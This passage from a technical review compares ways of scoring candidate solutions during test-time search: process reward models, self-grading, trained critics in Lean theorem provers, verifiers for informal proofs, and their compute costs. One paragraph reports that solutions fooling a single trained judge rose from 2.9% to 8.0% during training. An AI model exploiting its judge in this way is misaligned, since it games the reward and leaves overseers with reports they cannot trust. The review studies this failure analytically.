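No single gap here is large enough to settle much. Llama's 2.3-point lead in beam search is about 12 problems out of 500. Both searches used the same problems, so only those that one search solved and the other didn't affect the comparison. If there were 60 such problems, the difference would have a standard error of about eight problems by chance alone, and a gap of 12 would be unremarkable. Gaps on AIME are much less reliable because it has only 30 problems. Llama's lead there in beam search is two-thirds of a problem, which is possible only because the figures are averages over runs, and Qwen's 10.7-point difference in MCTS is about three problems.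 Huang and colleagues give no error bars for these rows. Some of their GSM8K figures for Qwen3-32B, such as 98.00%, can't come from one pass over all 1,319 test problems, so the samples may have been smaller than the full benchmarks.

In the Llama rows, the PRM did better with both algorithms on all three benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than any single row. However, these rows all use the same policy, and the PRM was itself made from that policy.

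When Qwen3-32B used MCTS on MATH-500, search guided by the model's own confidence scored four points higher than search guided by the PRM, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The extra tokens were probably not the cause, because confidence still led when Huang and colleagues' budgeting method cut both searches to under 20,000 tokens per problem. A better explanation may be that the PRM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, is a poor judge of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's work. Because Qwen3-32B is both stronger and from another model family, the experiment can't show which difference matters.

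The PRM also shortened the search with Llama on MATH-500. Beam search generated 32% fewer tokens under the PRM than under confidence, and took 151 seconds per problem instead of 235. However, it needed more computation, because an 8B PRM has to process each of the 8,100 tokens that the 8B policy generates. The total is equivalent to at least 16,200 tokens, compared with 11,900 for confidence. With Qwen3-32B, where the token counts were equal, the PRM made the search 8% slower.

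### Self-grading against a PRM

Self-grading is the internal signal most like a PRM. Li and colleagues compared Xie and colleagues' self-evaluation beam search with ordinary beam search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used six small policies with thinking mode off. The table shows the PRM's accuracy minus that of self-grading, in percentage points. The benchmarks are the same as in the tests of Entropy-Gated Branching, so AIME again has 90 problems.

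| Policy | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME | CFA Level I | CFA Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.2 | +5.9 | +2.2 | +2.8 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +1.1 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.2 | +1.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.2 | +4.8 | −7.8 | +5.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.0 | +2.3 | −1.1 | +4.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.6 | −4.4 |

The PRM won 19 of the 30 comparisons, tied three and lost eight. On MATH-500 and GSM8K together, its average lead fell from 5.1 points with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.6 with Qwen3-8B, and from 4.0 points with the smallest Llama model to 2.4 with the largest. The narrowing lead is consistent with larger policies grading their own work better, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. The PRM has 7 billion parameters in every comparison, so it is several times the size of the weakest policies and slightly smaller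 than the strongest.

Half of the PRM's losses were on CFA Level II, where self-grading gave better results for four of the six policies. The PRM was trained on mathematics, so the change of domain could explain this, but the PRM was ahead for five policies on the easier Level I. On AIME, the large loss with Llama-3.2-1B is a difference of seven problems. Self-grading scored exactly 11.1% with all three Llama models, although their other results differ widely, so that column deserves little weight.

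The two searches also use different selection rules. The self-evaluation search draws the surviving candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, while the PRM search always keeps the top four. Random selection preserves variety and can help when a score is unreliable, as Yu and colleagues found. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the selection rule. Using the PRM's scores with the random rule would have separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the rule.

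The searches in the table had a budget of 16 candidates per round. In a separate test with a budget of 32, PRM beam search scored 2.5 points higher than self-grading.

### Formal proofs: a critic and an exact checker

A value score has a different job when a program can check every proof, because the search doesn't need the score to choose its final answer. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a proof is a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or returns the statements still to be proved, and a false proof can't pass.

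But Lean checks only whether a tactic is legal, not whether it helps. Suppose the goal is to prove that x² + 1 is positive for every number x. A legal tactic can replace this goal with proving that x is positive. That would imply the original statement, but it is false for some x, so this branch can never lead to a proof. A trained scorer, called a critic in this field, can learn to recognise such dead ends.

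Provers often use best-first search, which works as follows:

1. Take the highest-scoring open state, meaning a set of statements still to be proved.
2. Sample several tactics from the policy and run them in Lean.
3. Drop the tactics that fail, and add the new states to the list of open ones.
4. Repeat until Lean accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out.

This method keeps valid states on its list even when they score low, so the search may return to them later, whereas beam search can discard them. A scoring error therefore slows the search, which misses the proof only if the budget runs out first.

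In Tencent's *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) kept this search and the 7B policy fixed and changed only the score. The untrained score was the average log-probability of the tokens in a tactic. The trained score came from a critic that predicts how many tactics remain before the proof is complete. Exact numbers are hard to predict, so the critic repeatedly halves the range of possible values. With a range of 1 to 8, it would reach 6 by choosing 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The actual range was 1 to 64, and the search compares two states by their coarse predictions before the fine ones.

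The table gives the percentage of theorems proved in the 244-theorem test set of miniF2F, a collection of formalised school and competition problems. The last row shows an older prover, included for comparison and tested with and without its own critic at the same tactic budget.

| Prover | Without critic | With critic | Extra theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanProver, version 14 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 7 |
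| HunyuanProver, version 16 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 9 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 59.4 | 65.9 | 16 |

A critic helped in all three cases, even though Lean rejects every false proof. With the critic, HunyuanProver found more long proofs, where search order matters most, but it took more steps on some of the easiest theorems.

Two months later, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, reported a higher score without a critic. Their search ranks a state by the log-probabilities of all the tactics on the path to it:

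score = Σ log p(a_t | s_t) / L^α,

where a_t is the tactic chosen at state s_t, L is the number of tactics so far, and α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by L^α is a form of length normalisation. With α = 0, which turns it off, a single tactic with probability 0.3 scores −1.20, while four tactics with probability 0.6 each score −2.04. With α = 0.5, the longer path scores −1.02 and comes first.

BFS-Prover with α = 0.5 proved 70.8% of the miniF2F theorems with a budget of about 2.5 million tactics per theorem. HunyuanProver proved 68.4% with 1.9 million, and InternLM2.5-StepProver proved 65.9% with 4.9 million, not counting the calls to their critics. Pooling runs with three values of α raised BFS-Prover's total to 73.0%.

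Xin and colleagues conclude that critics and more complex searches may be unnecessary. Their result shows that a prover can do well without them, but the provers they compare use different policies, so it doesn't measure what a critic would have added to BFS-Prover. HunyuanProver's comparison isolates the critic's effect, but its untrained score is weaker than BFS-Prover's because it covers only one tactic rather than the whole path. A better untrained score might have closed some of the gap with the critic.

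A great deal of feedback from Lean also shaped BFS-Prover's probabilities, much as correct answers shaped confidence in Guided by Gut. BFS-Prover's policy was trained for ten rounds on proofs that the search had found and Lean had accepted. A final round made tactics that caused errors less likely relative to those that led to a proof. The score still needs no second network during the search.

Whether a critic is worthwhile depends on how much the prover would gain by using the same computation for more search. According to Xin and colleagues, a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls. BFS-Prover's own success rate rose from 65.0% to 70.8% when the number of search attempts grew from 64 to 2,048, or about 1.2 points per doubling. HunyuanProver's critic added 3.7 points. If the two systems scale alike, the critic helped about as much as three doublings of search attempts would, while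 requiring roughly the computation of one.

Later progress came mostly from other changes. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept best-first search in BFS-Prover-V2 and reached 95.1% on miniF2F, or 232 of the 244 theorems. They trained the policy for many more rounds and added a planner, a general reasoning model that splits a theorem into smaller statements. Several provers work on these in parallel, and each proved statement becomes a known fact for the remaining ones. If the provers can't prove a statement, the planner can revise the plan. Shorter proofs also depend less on how well the score predicts which steps will eventually lead to a proof, since a search for a five-tactic proof has fewer chances to go wrong than a search for a 50-tactic one.

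Their training data offer some support for using the policy's probability as a score. They removed the tactics to which the policy assigned the lowest probability, because these were often needlessly complicated. They also removed the tactics with the highest probability, because the policy had little left to learn from them.

In *Magenta* (2026), a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the results guide the next attempt. Lean serves partly as a critic, because its feedback shows where a proof failed as well as whether it did. With this feedback, a 7B model solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It spent the most tokens on problems 3 and 6, which are usually the hardest.

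### Proofs without an exact checker

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, and no program can rule out the false ones. A trained verifier then also has to choose the final answer, so its mistakes matter much more. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such a system, built around MiniMax's M3 model. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold on both.

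The system scores whole proofs, not steps. The company's own account, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, gives a typical procedure:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs of the same statement.
2. M3 checks each proof four times, listing any errors, and the program combines the verdicts into one score.
3. The program picks four varied, high-scoring proofs. For each, M3 writes one version with local repairs and one that starts again from a new direction.
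4. M3 checks the new proofs, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. It ends early if at least two proofs pass all four checks.
5. The best proofs enter a knockout tournament, in which M3 compares two at a time and the majority of three votes decides.

In total, this can produce 112 proofs and 448 checks. M3 performs every step at answer time, including verification, so there is no separate verifier network. Its ability to verify was trained, unlike an untrained internal signal. MiniMax trained a copy of the model specifically to find errors, then merged that ability into M3. The training labels came from other companies' strongest models, and a proof counted as good only if every judge approved it.

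That rule is strict because false approvals are so damaging when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 1% of the candidates are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones. Then only 15% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Cutting false approvals to 0.5% raises that share to 65%. Even if the stricter verifier accepted just half of the correct proofs, the share would still be 50%. If Lean made the final check, all the accepted proofs would be correct in each of these cases.

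Search can make this problem worse, because each round favours proofs that the verifier scores highly. MiniMax saw an extreme form of it when training an earlier model with a single judge. The share of solutions that the judge scored high but an independent scorer scored low rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. A search over 112 proofs applies much less pressure than training does, but the same problem is why the early stop requires two flawless proofs instead of one. According to MiniMax, one of the most useful changes was to make the verifier separate what a proof states from what the verifier has filled in.

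These results show that a trained verifier can support a strong system without an exact checker, but not how much the verifier contributes, because they include no version of the search that uses a different score.

A weaker verifier can add very little. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a 4B verifier for ordinary-language proofs with supervision grounded in Lean, then uses it to choose one of 16 proofs. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A verifier trained in the same way on PRM800K reached 33.2%. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so at most 38% of those it accepted could have been correct. An exact checker would have found a correct proof whenever the 16 contained one.

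The same comparison again shows that error detection and selection are only loosely connected. *LeanPRM*'s verifier beat the PRM800K verifier by 14.4 points on the paper's own proof-checking benchmark, but by only 2.7 points when choosing among proofs.

### What it costs to score every step

Two common ways of scoring a long solution require very different amounts of compute. One runs a 7B PRM after every step, and the other runs a 1.5B value model after every block of 4,096 tokens, as in Value-Guided Search. A solution of 16,384 tokens with 64-token steps has 256 steps, or four blocks. By the formula Smirnov and colleagues use, a 7B policy needs 2 × 7 billion × 16,384, or about 229 trillion, operations to write it.

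A scorer that stores its earlier results processes each token once, however often it gives a score. Without stored results, it must process the whole partial solution again at every call. The PRM then processes 64 × (1 + 2 + … + 256), or about 2.1 million tokens, and the value model 4,096 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or about 41,000.

| Scorer | Calls | Trillion operations, results stored | Trillion operations, everything read again |
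|---|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, every 64 tokens | 256 | 229 | 29,475 |
| 1.5B value model, every 4,096 tokens | 4 | 49 | 123 |

If the software stores each scorer's results, the PRM takes 4.7 times as much computation as the value model, which is the ratio of their sizes. Without stored results, it takes 240 times as much, and scoring the solution takes 129 times as many operations as writing it. Frequent scoring is therefore practical only with stored results. Even then, the search has to pause 256 times for PRM scores, compared with four times for the value model, which can slow it down more than the extra computation alone would. At two bytes per parameter, the PRM also takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3 for the value model.

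The computation used for scoring could instead generate more solutions for a majority vote. For a 7B policy with a budget of 64 solutions, running the PRM with stored results takes as much computation as generating another 64, and running the value model takes as much as generating about 14. For a 32B policy, the figures are 14 and 3. A scorer of a given size is therefore easier to justify with a larger policy, provided it can still score that policy's solutions accurately.

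Scoring less often can also waste computation. If the policy makes a fatal mistake at a random point in a block, it generates another 2,048 tokens on average before the search can drop that block. With a 7B policy, those tokens take 29 trillion operations. The value model saves 180 trillion operations per solution compared with the PRM, which is more than six such mistakes would waste, and the solution has only four blocks. With a 32B policy, each mistake wastes 131 trillion operations, so two mistakes would waste more than the value model saves. This comparison assumes that the PRM stores its results and detects each mistake at once. The AIME results for Qwen3-8B give little reason to expect such prompt detection.
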